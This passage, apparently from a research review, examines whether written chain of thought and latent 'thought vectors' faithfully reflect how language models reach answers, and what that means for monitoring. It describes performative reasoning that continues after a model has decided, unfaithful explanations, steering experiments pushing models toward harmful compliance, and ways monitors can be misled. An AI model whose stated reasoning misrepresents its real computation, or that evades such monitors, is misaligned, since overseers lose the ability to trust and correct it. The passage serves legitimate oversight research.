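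The paraphrase test could be adapted for thought vectors. Researchers would decode what numbers they can from a vector, build a new vector from those numbers alone, and check whether the model gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the model was using something the decoder missed. The test would require a way to turn text back into thought vectors, which Amos and colleagues' model already has.

More recent evidence comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, who studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

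- a probe predicted it from the model's internal states
- the model itself had to answer at once
- another language model read the text so far and reported whether it already indicated an answer.

On MMLU, where many questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the benchmarks was weaker, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

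Boppana and colleagues call the early-answer cases performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, so much of the text wasn't needed for the answer.

But "performative" may be too strong for some of these cases. A forced answer shows that the model could answer at that point, but the model may still go on to check that answer properly. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed large shifts between answers, which suggests that these passages reflect real uncertainty. The evidence was mixed on whether the passages and the shifts happened at the same moment.

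Written steps and thought vectors therefore have a similar weakness, because models often rely less on either when they can answer without them, as Coconut does on logic puzzles. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also separates general faithfulness from the results of planting a hint in the question, which tests only whether the model admits to using that hint. Boppana and colleagues list *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) among the studies showing that written reasoning can be unfaithful.

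Written reasoning still has an advantage, because anyone can compare it with the question and the answer. If the text says there are 3 cuts a year and the bill is 500 dollars, a reader can see that something is wrong. A reader has to decode a thought vector before making that comparison, and a pure scaffold has no input-specific content to compare.

### What this means for monitoring

A probe on perfectly constant vectors gives every input the same score, so it flags all of them or none. Nearly constant vectors still need testing, because small differences can carry a usable signal, as they did for ring counts in LatentChem's vectors. Kshirsagar similarly warns, from work on chess, that monitoring tools can't rely on thoughts having readable content that the model uses, because this seems to depend on the training method and the domain.

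The signal may also be in only some of the latent positions. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, found that a detector's accuracy at identifying planted misaligned reasoning was highest at the first latent token, at 89.4%, and fell to 58.3% by the sixth.

Latent reasoning doesn't need to meet all three requirements to warn of harmful behavior. If a latent vector reliably differs when a model is about to do something harmful, a probe can use that difference even if the model doesn't. But the link may be accidental and break on new inputs or after further training. Explaining a decision, or changing it by editing the latent tokens, also requires the decision to depend on those tokens.

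Such edits can have little effect. In steering experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried to make four models comply with harmful requests by pushing their internal states away from a direction associated with malicious instructions. Editing the written reasoning worked about half the time on the two Llama models and 12% of the time on Qwen and Falcon. Editing the latent tokens worked at most 10% of the time on any of the four. A developer who tried to make these models safer by editing their latent tokens might have as little success.

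Readable vectors carry a different risk, which Aswal and colleagues call false interpretability. A monitor might decode a sensible calculation from the latent positions and report no problem, even though the model gets its answer from a different computation. Aswal and colleagues cite work by Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in which the Jacobian lens suggested a strategy that interventions on the same directions didn't support. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

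If the thought vectors are a fixed pattern, a monitor has to examine the rest of the run, including the prompt positions, the internal states at the latent positions and any text the model writes. Results from Boppana and colleagues suggest that this can work. Their probes that used a single token's state predicted the final answer at close to chance, but those that combined states from many positions succeeded. The probes were trained on models that reason in words, so they would need to be retrained and tested on latent reasoning models.
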